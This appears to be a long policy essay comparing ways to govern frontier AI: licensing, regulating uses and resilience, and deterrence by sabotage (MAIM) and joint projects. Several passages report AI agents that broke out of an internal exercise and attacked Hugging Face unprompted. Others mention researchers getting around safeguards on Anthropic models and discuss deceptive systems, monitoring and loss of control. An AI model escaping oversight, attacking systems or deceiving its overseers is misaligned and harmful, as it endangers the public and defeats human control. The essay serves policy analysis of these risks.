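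**Registration.** The company tells its national regulator how much compute it will use, where, and for what. Belfield suggests that data centres should also report how customers use them, which gives the regulator a second source. If the company had declared only $10^{26}$ FLOP, the chips should have finished in 29 days, and the regulator would know to make the company account for the other 58. The company might have an innocent explanation, such as failed attempts or work on an older model.

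A company would have to pass security and governance audits before getting permission to start training, because the weights become worth stealing well before the run ends. Auditors would check who could copy the weights and whether anyone who can halt the run is independent of the people under pressure to finish it. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, would have federal agencies define hazard levels and the safeguards each requires, as they do for nuclear sites and laboratories that handle pathogens. The company would then know in advance what protection it needed to build.

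**Training.** Examiners inside the company watch the run and test saved copies of the model. Written reports alone might be too slow. ARI would have developers report quarterly on how far they have automated AI research, and report any material change within four business days. In four days, this run would perform about $1.4 \times 10^{25}$ operations, more than the total that brings a model under the EU's strictest rules.

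**Evaluation.** Scholefield and colleagues cite Righetti's argument that a finished model that fails difficult questions about viruses is probably safe in that respect, but one that answers them may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. Righetti suggests designing tests whose results would convince politicians that a pause was justified, for example a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon. Such a trial could easily take longer than the training run.

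The company now presents its safety case, arguing that the model can be released with certain safeguards. If the trial was inconclusive, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. Righetti assumes that officials must show that a model is dangerous, so the company could release it. Miotti and Wasil, also cited by Scholefield and colleagues, would require the developer to provide positive evidence of safety, so the company could not. Since evaluations cannot yet certify that a system is safe, inconclusive results will probably be common, and the burden of proof might decide more cases than the tests do.

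The regulator can approve the model, refuse it, or attach conditions, such as releasing it first to a few trusted institutions. A refusal also has to cover use inside the company, including in AI research.

The decision also needs rules of its own. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, De Mooy (2026) distinguishes a governance process, which has published thresholds, deadlines and accountability, from a government's mere discretion. She accepts that officials may need to keep their tests secret, but they can still publish the level of ability that triggers a review, as American export rules have long published limits for encryption and computer hardware.

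**The appeal.** Developers fear sudden government restrictions like those imposed on Anthropic in June 2026. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts how researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way around the safeguards on two Anthropic models, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary. Within about a day, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from providing the models to any foreigner without a licence. Anthropic shut them down for everyone, and the public could not use the main one again for 18 days. The company said the department's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

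In the imagined case, the company would get written reasons and a prompt hearing before people who had not made the original decision. The refusal would have to stay in force in the meantime, because nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public. In the United States, the company might also challenge the refusal in court on free speech grounds. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that restricting a model's open release, or online access to it, would be a prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before it happens. American courts are very reluctant to allow prior restraints.

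If the national regulator approved the model carelessly, the network of institutes in Scholefield and colleagues' design could order a pause. Trager and colleagues' organisation would judge only the country's regulation, not the model. If it found the regulation below standard, it could withdraw the country's certificate, but by then the model might have been in use for months. This design protects company secrets better, but it might be too slow for a system that could escape control.

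### What the developers and their staff ask for

Some of the people who would need a licence now say they want regulation. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for compulsory testing and auditing of frontier models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes him saying their release "should be blocked or reversed" if they failed to meet high standards. Anthropic's framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would require developers to publish regular risk reports and bring in at least one qualified independent evaluator. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations, according to Quartz (2026).

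By September, Amodei wanted AI development itself to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

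Amodei had thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense, because researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones of 2023. He thinks they can learn much more from today's models, and that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such cooperation difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk also approved, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he said research was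 unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would not address the dangers of development inside the companies.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) said a law should include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on the overall pace, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still called a pause infeasible and undesirable. He also wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they had obeyed every rule.

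Employees of AI companies made a similar appeal in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking governments to pace development. Fist, Khan and colleagues replied in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They agree that AI research is moving towards full automation but are unsure how much this will speed up progress or how dangerous it will be. If pacing became necessary, they would first define the point at which automated research posed severe risks. Past that point, governments would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into safety work or into spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues would prepare for this now without yet committing to it, partly because a badly designed regulator could itself do harm.

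OpenAI has moved in the same direction. Its June blueprint for federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), acknowledged early signs of AI improving itself, and in September the company called for mandatory national rules. The developers' proposals are much firmer on national law than on international measures. Amodei leaves agreement with authoritarian states to the last step, "to the extent this is possible", whereas Trager and colleagues would build the whole system around an international standard.

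### Who gains from a licence?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei wants to slow a race his own company is winning, while it prepares to sell shares to the public. Karpf is willing to believe that the concern is genuine, but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Critics can point to Amodei's essay, which promises developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If all companies slow down equally, the leading company stays ahead. The Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, made the same complaint on China's behalf, charging that the plan would hold the country back through "regulatory monopolies" (quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

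Licensing can also favour large companies because a review costs money, though how much this matters depends on the threshold. Suppose a review costs \$20 million and a chip costs \$2 an hour to rent, both invented figures. The imagined run would cost about \$417 million in compute, so the review would add about 5%, which would make little difference to a serious competitor. A run of $10^{21}$ FLOP, the lowest threshold in Scholefield and colleagues' list, would cost about \$1,400, and the same review would make it unaffordable. A high threshold therefore answers most of this objection for now. But better algorithms will lead regulators to lower the threshold, and the rules will then cover companies and universities that can't afford a large legal department, unless reviews become cheaper too.

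Rasser instead replies that the companies already have this kind of influence. In June a competitor's unpublished claim reached a cabinet member and, about a day later, Anthropic's models were under restriction. He would create a review agency by statute, with safeguards against capture and the same procedure for every developer. Ball, who helped to draft the Trump administration's AI plan, doubts in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that a single agency could cope with so many kinds of risk, or resist pressure from the industry and from its opponents. He would have private organisations do much of the checking. Rasser argues persuasively that informal power is worse than an agency with written rules, but there would still be a strong incentive to capture an agency able to stop the most valuable companies in the world.

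### Who pays the auditor?

Private auditors have a conflict of interest because they need to keep their clients. Under the voluntary commitments that leading developers made with the White House in 2026, each company chooses its own auditor. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* presents this as an advantage, because companies can hire real experts without waiting for the government to license them. But a company can also replace an auditor who finds too many problems.

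Early experience with embedded evaluators is mixed. thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have let evaluators in but given them less access than promised, largely to protect their intellectual property. He also complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy Californian law while keeping another that it treats as the real one. An auditor who saw only the legal version could truthfully report that the company had complied.

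Supporters of licensing answer that the state should appoint the examiners. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes stationing them inside companies, as federal regulators do at large banks and nuclear plants, and punishing companies that hide known risks. A regulator could fund this with a levy on all developers and assign the examiners itself, so that no company could dismiss one. Examiners would then not depend on the company they inspect for their pay, but they would still rely on it to explain its systems, and many of them would probably have worked in the industry or hope to. Rotating them between companies would help, as would letting company staff report problems to them in confidence.

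### Does a licence legitimise the race?

Supporters of a ban object that a licence would give companies official permission to continue a race that nobody should be running. Thezvi makes this point against Anthropic, which says it must be near the front to pull others towards good practice. He argues that by racing it also pushes them to go faster, and he thinks even its best practice is badly inadequate. He says Amodei's essay doesn't explain why Amodei believes AI can be built safely, and he would like Amodei to say whether he would want a pause that included every country.

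Amodei answers that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that its benefits are very large, and that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could proceed safely. Licensing is meant to replace voluntary promises like the last one. Supporters of licensing have a better reply, which is that a ban would also need registration, reports from data centres and trained inspectors, so a country that already had them could move to a ban in weeks if the evidence worsened. But financial pressure would work against a ban, because each approved model would bring in revenue and investors and make the next refusal more expensive.

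Whether licensing restrains the race or merely gives it official approval will depend on how often the authority refuses a license, and on what grounds. In the earlier illustration, each of the five developers had to keep its yearly chance of an uncorrected breach to about 0.2%. Before approving a model, the authority would need some reason to believe that the developer's risk was about that low, and if the number of licensed developers doubled, the limit for each would have to halve.

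## The case for regulating uses and building resilience instead

A ban and a licensing system both depend on governments being able to control what developers build. A third group of writers thinks the law can govern how people use AI inside a country, but not how capable AI becomes worldwide. They would regulate uses and put most of the remaining effort into resilience, meaning the ability of hospitals, power grids and other institutions to withstand and recover from harm.

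Steven Koonin, a former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, has made the fullest case against controlling development. In *Regulating AI Development*, a working paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, Koonin (2026) accepts rules on AI in hiring, lending, medicine or policing, which already exist and which each country can enforce on its own territory. He objects that people treat these rules as evidence that governments could also regulate development. He thinks regulating development faces three obstacles that careful drafting cannot remove.

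### Koonin's three obstacles

The first obstacle is that inspectors would have little to look for. A nuclear weapons programme needs uranium or plutonium and large industrial plants, which satellites and inspectors can find. A biological weapons programme needs much less, but companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and spies might notice a government vaccinating its own people before an attack. Koonin thinks AI development leaves no such signs. A data centre that trains a model looks like one that forecasts the weather, anyone who has a model's weights can copy them in seconds, and researchers have published the main methods. He writes that "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice" for a determined developer.

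Koonin also argues that countries keep agreements while compliance requires little sacrifice and break them when it requires more. His main example is climate policy, where governments promised to cut emissions, then withdrew, revised their targets or missed them, because the costs fell on voters at home while the whole world shared the benefits. AI also brings military power, so a country that held back would risk its security as well as its income. Outsiders could check compliance in an open democracy but not in an authoritarian state, so a treaty might restrain only the countries that worry Koonin least.

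Finally, Koonin thinks the benefits of AI would make restraint politically hard to sustain. Most countries gave up few tangible benefits by not building nuclear weapons, but limits on AI would upset oncologists, farmers, teachers and software developers, and he doubts that any government could resist them indefinitely. He grants that many Americans are angry about AI, but he thinks they object to its effects on jobs, policing and energy use, not to American leadership in developing it.

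For similar reasons, Koonin doubts that supervision modelled on banking would be enough. Banks put up with examiners because they need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. An AI company that found its supervisor intolerable could move abroad or publish its models.

### What he would do instead

Koonin would keep part of the banking model. Frontier developers in the United States would record their models' capabilities, safety test results and any incidents, and would show these records in confidence to a government body. That body could require fixes, but it would not approve each release. In the previous section's imagined training run, examiners might learn as much as they would under a licensing system, but they could not stop the run by refusing a licence. Koonin warns that even this paperwork could turn into "compliance theater".

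He also wants the government to protect infrastructure against AI-enabled attacks, learn to detect and counter hostile AI systems, and secure the weights of American models. He wants the United States to stay at the frontier because he expects somebody to build more capable AI no matter what any one country does.

Koonin would limit treaties to a few uses with severe dangers and small benefits: weapons that kill without meaningful human control, AI that designs biological or chemical weapons, and AI-enabled attacks on the command systems of nuclear forces. He models this on the screening of DNA orders. But DNA screening works because a buyer has to order a physical product. A government could design a pathogen or prepare an attack on a command system using the same computers it uses for other work, so two of his three treaties would have much the same inspection problem as a limit on training.

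Finally, he proposes public funding for interpretability research, the study of how a model works inside. He argues that companies spend too little on it because everyone shares the benefits. He thinks success could make oversight easier. The research would help an examiner who already has the model, but not someone looking for a hidden one.

### AI as a normal technology

Koonin argues that governments can't control development worldwide, while the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that they mostly don't need to. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. A new method must become a useful product, and then people have to adopt it and reorganise their work around it. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after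 Edison's first power station, until their owners redesigned them. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. AI has improved a lot since then, but Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* still described adoption by mainstream businesses as slow in November 2026.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence a poor basis for policy because they don't think intelligence runs along a single scale. They focus on power, the ability to change one's surroundings. They accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable, and they would prevent a loss of control by denying capable systems the power to do catastrophic harm. An AI system would have access only to what its task required, monitors would watch it, and automatic cut-outs would stop it if it crossed a set limit. They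 also expect people to notice bad systems early, since one that took orders too literally would fail at minor jobs before anybody trusted it with major ones. Early failures wouldn't expose a system that behaves well until it gains power, but they call such deception an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it.

Narayanan and Kapoor take a similar approach to misuse. A model can't distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's, so making it refuse would either block honest users or fail to stop dishonest ones. They would rely more on email filters, safer browsers and staff training. They would screen orders for dangerous materials to guard against biological attacks.

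Narayanan and Kapoor oppose non-proliferation, meaning limits on who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences, export controls or bans on publishing weights. Such limits would leave fewer companies making the models. Many products would then share the same flaws, and only those companies' researchers would have enough access to study the models properly. If somebody leaked the weights or found a cheaper way to train, a country that had relied on keeping AI scarce would have few other defences. They also object on principle to restricting people's freedom because of predictions that reasonable people reject.

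AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) makes a related case against copying nuclear controls. AI has far more civilian uses than nuclear technology, and no ingredient as easy to withhold as enriched uranium. A slightly worse AI model is also only slightly less useful, whereas even a crude atomic bomb transforms a country's position. The article concedes that superintelligence might be an exception if it gave its creator a lasting lead. It recommends working through existing kinds of institution, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). These are surprising choices, since the FDA keeps new drugs off the market until it approves them, and the ICAO was a model for Trager and colleagues' plan to certify countries.

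### How the argument changed in 2026

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted that AI's economic effects would be slow, but argued that its unforeseen dangers justified extraordinary regulation. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for businesses to adopt AI, so slow diffusion gives little protection against misuse. Safety then depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability. They point to automated bug-finding programs, which have outperformed unaided people for years. Attackers could download these programs for free, but defenders used them to repair their software.

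Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that governments have neglected resilience. Resilience requires money from Congress and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a company acting alone. This is a serious weakness in a plan that depends on governments building resilience. There has been some progress since. Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind* reports that the head of the White House's new Super Intelligence Force has to prepare "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", but those plans still need funding.

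By July, Narayanan (2026) was saying in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the whole framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* a research organisation that will look for early signs of this. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had written. The three still want resilience to be central, as part of a wider set of defences that includes alignment.

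Supporters of a ban can accept most of this and reply that they are worried about the exception. Others in the industry think it is close. The same month, Meta's chief AI officer wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving" and warned that people could lose control of AI that improves itself, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. An executive's prediction is weak evidence, but so are a few rejected papers, since the next models may do better.

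### Is a cloud account enough?

Koonin's remark about the credit card is true of some AI work, such as running or modifying a published model, which anyone can do on a few rented chips. His own example of a hard-to-detect project, a model with 70 billion parameters, would need more chips than that. Training it on 10 trillion tokens would take about $4.2 \times 10^{24}$ operations. A thousand rented chips of the kind in the earlier examples would need about four months, which would cost roughly \$6 million at \$2 per chip per hour. A wealthy individual could afford that, though the cloud company would know it had a large customer.

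The largest training runs need far more computing power than an ordinary cloud account provides. The run imagined in the previous section, which used 100,000 chips, would take about 3,000 years on eight rented ones. Koonin is therefore wrong to suggest that someone could carry out a run of this size from a bedroom. Whether foreign inspectors could find a government's own data centre and tell what it was doing is a separate technical question.

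He might reply that it will be one day. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling each year, the \$417 million cost of the imagined run would fall within five years to

$$\frac{\$417 \text{ million}}{3^{5}} \approx \$1.7 \text{ million},$$

even if chips got no cheaper. This supports Koonin's view that controls on compute cannot hold forever. It also gives governments a reason to use those controls while the largest runs are still conspicuous. *Radical Optionality* argues for building the capacity to govern AI now, because a government that waits for certainty may find it is too late. Kapoor and Narayanan would answer that restrictions on access buy a few months at most, so preparing for the day they fail is more urgent.

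Koonin's scepticism is also hard to reconcile with his hopes for American leadership. If published methods and rented computers were enough to build frontier AI, no country could stay ahead for long. The United States leads partly because frontier AI needs huge numbers of scarce chips, which inspectors could count.

### Would countries really refuse to hold back?

Recent American opinion counts against Koonin's claim that people object only to how others use AI. Wiblin reports that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. He also thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest cause of the voter backlash in the 2026 congressional elections. But Koonin's argument is about whether support would last once people had to give something up, which a poll taken beforehand can't show.

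The slow diffusion that Narayanan and Kapoor describe suggests that restraint would do less harm than Koonin fears. If businesses take years to learn to use the models they already have, most farmers and hospitals would lose little at first from a halt to work on new ones. Researchers would lose more, because they can use a new ability immediately. Mint notes that OpenAI recently released 722 mathematical manuscripts with claimed answers to 377 open questions, and a halt would delay further work of that kind.

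Whether Koonin's comparison with climate policy holds depends on the kind of danger AI poses. A country that keeps burning coal gets the cheap energy and shares the damage with everyone else. In *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?*, Basu describes AI companies as caught in a similar trap, the prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the others do, although all would be better off if they all slowed down. But racing is attractive only if the winner can use what it builds. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, told Scripps News (*Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies*) that neither Americans nor Chinese would benefit from a system that nobody controlled. Koonin's pessimism would still apply if the American or Chinese government thought the danger was small or trusted its own engineers to manage it.

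### What if nobody is misusing it?

Rules on use are written for cases where someone is using the AI, but the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had broken out of an internal exercise that involved no customer. A 2025 paper from the Carnegie Endowment had already warned that rules on models and uses might miss the most distinctive risks of frontier development. It proposed regulating the large companies that do this development, which is close to what Koonin's confidential supervisor would do.

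Resilience fared better. According to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*, the attack went on for days, and nobody stepped in until Hugging Face, the intended victim, noticed what the developer had missed and raised the alarm. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defences against criminals also work against a system acting on its own, and here they seem to be right. Those defences would also be useful under a ban on superintelligence, in case somebody broke it.

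The earlier illustration of five developers gives a rough idea of how much outside defences would help. If they stopped half of the breaches that would otherwise go uncorrected, the chance of at least one uncorrected breach over ten years would fall from 64% to about 39%. To get it below 10%, they would have to stop about nine in ten. These figures could be too hopeful, because a very capable system might defeat the outside defences with the same skills that got it past its developer.

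Resilience also requires that enough of society survives to recover. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* calls for licensing and the power to halt development to be in place before an existential catastrophe, because insurance and compensation funds could not make up for one. Narayanan and Kapoor would question whether such a catastrophe is likely enough to justify these measures.

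Narayanan and Kapoor divide resilience policies into four groups and say that three would help whatever happens. These include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. The fourth, which includes open release of models and competition among regulators, would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these policies cautiously and being ready to change course, but no government can withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

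Resilience may also depend on some restraint. In April 2026, Ball described how Anthropic withheld its Mythos model because of the model's hacking skills, while companies including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase joined a project to repair the flaws Mythos had found. The delay gave the defenders a head start. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release could help in this way.

### What does American leadership restrain?

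Koonin would rather have the most capable AI in the hands of companies that answer to courts and voters. This is a reasonable argument about misuse, since a hostile government might use a lead for attacks or repression. It is weaker when the concern is loss of control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a leading American company, and American ownership did not keep them under control. A lead reduces this danger only if the leader is more careful than its rivals would be, and the time spent on that care uses up the lead.

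Basu doubts that a monopoly encourages restraint, because the only country to use atomic bombs in war did so when no other country had them. But that is a single case from a world war, and the fear of retaliation that came later would not prevent an accident. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, comes closer to Koonin's conclusion, though from the opposite premise. It argues that the West must stay in charge of AI because people cannot easily control it.

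Fist and colleagues give a clearer reason for seeking leadership. They would extend the American lead over China to gain time for managing risks and a stronger position in negotiations, while working on resilience and ways to verify an agreement. According to Mint, the lead is only a few months, but that could allow a few more months of testing if somebody had the authority to require it.

The supervisor Koonin proposes could not withhold approval for a release, but the American government found a way to do so in June 2026. Koonin's paper describes that month's executive order on testing as voluntary. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, Ball argues that it had quickly become compulsory preapproval in practice, and that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to pass. The government restricted Anthropic and had OpenAI's next model limited to a small group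 of American companies. Koonin is right that withholding approval could not stop a developer in another country. But if no public body can hold back a release at home either, the companies alone will decide whether to use any of their lead for safety.

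## The case that state power, rather than law, will set the limits

Koonin wants the United States to stay ahead in AI because he doesn't expect any law to hold every country back. A fourth group of writers, many of them from defence policy, considers how other governments would react to that lead. If superintelligence could give one country power over all the others, its rivals might threaten it, insist on a share in its project, or make a deal with it rather than wait to see how it behaved. A frontier developer could then face limits even in a country with no AI regulator.

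Some American officials already talk as if the winner of an AI race will take everything. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that the United States might lose such a race, that the race might start a war, and that everyone might lose control of the AI it produces. They also say that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

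### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known proposal of this kind is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. It describes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a government that saw a rival nearing dominance through AI would sabotage the rival's project before it finished. The sabotage might begin with covert interference, then escalate to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Each government holds back from a bid for dominance because it knows that one would provoke this response.

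The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, but the two threats work at different times. A country that suffers a nuclear first strike can still hit back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the effect as a threshold. Let $V$ be the value of a successful first strike, $\pi$ the chance that it destroys the enemy's arsenal, $D$ the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and $I$ the cost of acting. The attacker breaks even when $\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I = 0$, so the prize must be worth at least

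$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}.$$

If $D$ is 100 and $I$ is 1, a strike with a 50% chance of success is worthwhile only for a prize above 102. If most of the enemy's missiles would survive and the chance of success is 5%, the prize has to exceed 1,920.

In the same model, the first country with an obedient AGI dominates its rivals completely, and a disobedient AGI ruins the rivals along with the leader. The rivals have no second strike in either case, so they have to act before the leader finishes. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) accordingly describes MAIM as preemption and compares it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

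### What the threat needs

Preemption can restrain a leader only under certain conditions. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney) compares MAIM with nuclear deterrence point by point, and the table draws mainly on that comparison.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals can see what is happening | A missile launch is visible in time to respond | Large data centres are visible, but a model's abilities are not |
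| Both sides recognise the line | A nuclear strike is unmistakable | Progress comes in small steps |
| The threatened blow would work | Enough weapons survive a first strike, and defences cannot stop them | Cyberattacks may fail, and owners can rebuild data centres |
| Escalation stays under control | Both sides know that a strike would bring a devastating reply | Nobody knows what reply an attack on a data centre would bring |

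Jason Ross Arnold doubts that rivals could observe each other's AI projects well enough for deterrence to work. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argues that spies can track chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm, which could matter just as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that had needed much less infrastructure than American frontier models. If American analysts mistook chips for a Chinese cloud service for a superintelligence project, the United States might attack without cause. If they overlooked a real project, they might not get another chance to stop it. Each side knows that the other must also decide whether to attack on uncertain evidence, which gives both a reason to strike early.

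Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal. That fairly answers the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but sabotage still can't deter a project that nobody has noticed. Their remedy is transparency, which the two sides would first have to agree on.

The line that should trigger sabotage is also in dispute. Hendrycks suggests using an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs do AI research without human involvement. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, thinks this is far too late, because a rival would have to detect the recursion and stop it in whatever time remained. He also expects developers to approach it gradually, so that no single step seems to justify an attack. Rendall and colleagues say the early stages have arguably begun.

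Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, under most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce a superintelligence, and that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have said they would respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive it would have to be, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. But everyone would notice a blackout, whereas two governments could honestly disagree about whether people still direct a company's research.

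### Would sabotage stop the work?

Frontier data centres cost billions of dollars, are too large and hot to bury easily, and depend on fragile supply chains. Abecassis accepts that a rival could damage them but doubts that it could halt development. Developers can restart a corrupted training run from an earlier saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. If an attack destroyed 11% of the 100,000 chips in the training run imagined earlier, and nobody replaced them, the run would take 98 days instead of 87. In war games Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese sides often sabotage each other's projects, and both projects continue more slowly.

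Sabotage that only delays a project may not deter anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a country that halts its own project loses about as much as one whose project is wrecked, so it might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that delay is still useful. A leader that expects sabotage must spend money on protection instead of research, and MAIM only has to last some years, until countries can verify one another's restraint. On that account, sabotage would give countries time to reach something like a treaty, but would not replace one.

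The leader's projects also have to stay vulnerable to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening them in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. This complicates licensing, because auditors would insist on strong protection for a model's weights. A developer would have to prevent criminals from stealing a model while leaving a foreign intelligence service able to ruin it.

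### Who deters the saboteur?

The United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might therefore decide that American superintelligence was a smaller risk than nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney describe how Washington could exploit this by threatening massive retaliation, hardening its data centres, hiding its progress and continuing to race. They call the strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines.

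Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say the aggressor is the country seeking total dominance, and expect other governments to accept this once they understand the stakes. At present, though, training a model is lawful and bombing a data centre is not, so the saboteur would appear to have started a war. Scher and colleagues' treaty would also allow military strikes, but only after every country had been told which activities break the rules.

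Some researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, would rather reduce the fear that makes preemption attractive. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making AI infrastructure more resilient without disrupting American progress. A country that expected to survive its rival's breakthrough would have less reason to attack, but the rideout strategy would do little to restrain a leading American developer.

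Sabotage could restrain even a leader that refused to cooperate, which neither a joint project nor a bargain could do. It could begin with spying alone, but Hendrycks and colleagues also want inspections to make the standoff more stable, and they expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept them. Abecassis calls this circular, because a government couldn't detect the violations it was threatening to punish until the threat had made rivals accept inspections. He would set the limit earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily. Seven months later he co-authored MIRI's treaty draft, which tries to set such a limit by agreement.

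### One project for everyone

Countries could also end the race by building frontier AI together and forbidding anyone to build it separately. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) compares such an International Monopoly with two alternatives.

They call the first alternative NPT+, after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would combine limits on the spread of the technology with norms for its use. They think it may be the necessary foundation for governing AI, because it is the only multilateral option with a strong precedent among powerful military technologies. But AI may be harder to contain than nuclear weapons. NPT+ would also let the leading countries keep the technology, so it might not restrain the developers closest to superintelligence.

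Verified restrictions on development and use could bind the leaders as well. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect these restrictions to address more risks, but argue that verification problems may have no technical solution and that major powers have not clearly accepted comparable limits before. They therefore reconsider an international monopoly, which many scholars and policymakers preferred in the early nuclear era.

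They expect a monopoly to need less invasive monitoring. One likely reason is that any frontier training outside the joint project would be a violation, so inspectors wouldn't have to judge whether each country's training stayed within agreed limits. Inspectors would still have to look for secret projects.

Emery-Xu and colleagues say the drawback is that national sovereignty could erode. The United States would have to give a body it didn't fully control its companies' most valuable work and AI that its armed forces might come to depend on. China would have to trust a project that would probably begin with mostly American technology. Either might refuse, and without both countries the project would be a large competitor rather than a monopoly. Countries with no frontier developer would have less to give up, and might gain influence if they got a vote.

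If everybody joined, the project could spend an extra year on safety without a rival overtaking it, which would remove the main excuse for rushing. But the project would then be the leading developer, and its members would need some way to stop it. Nobody outside it would have a comparable system to check its work, or perhaps to defend against a system that escaped.

### A bargain while one side is behind

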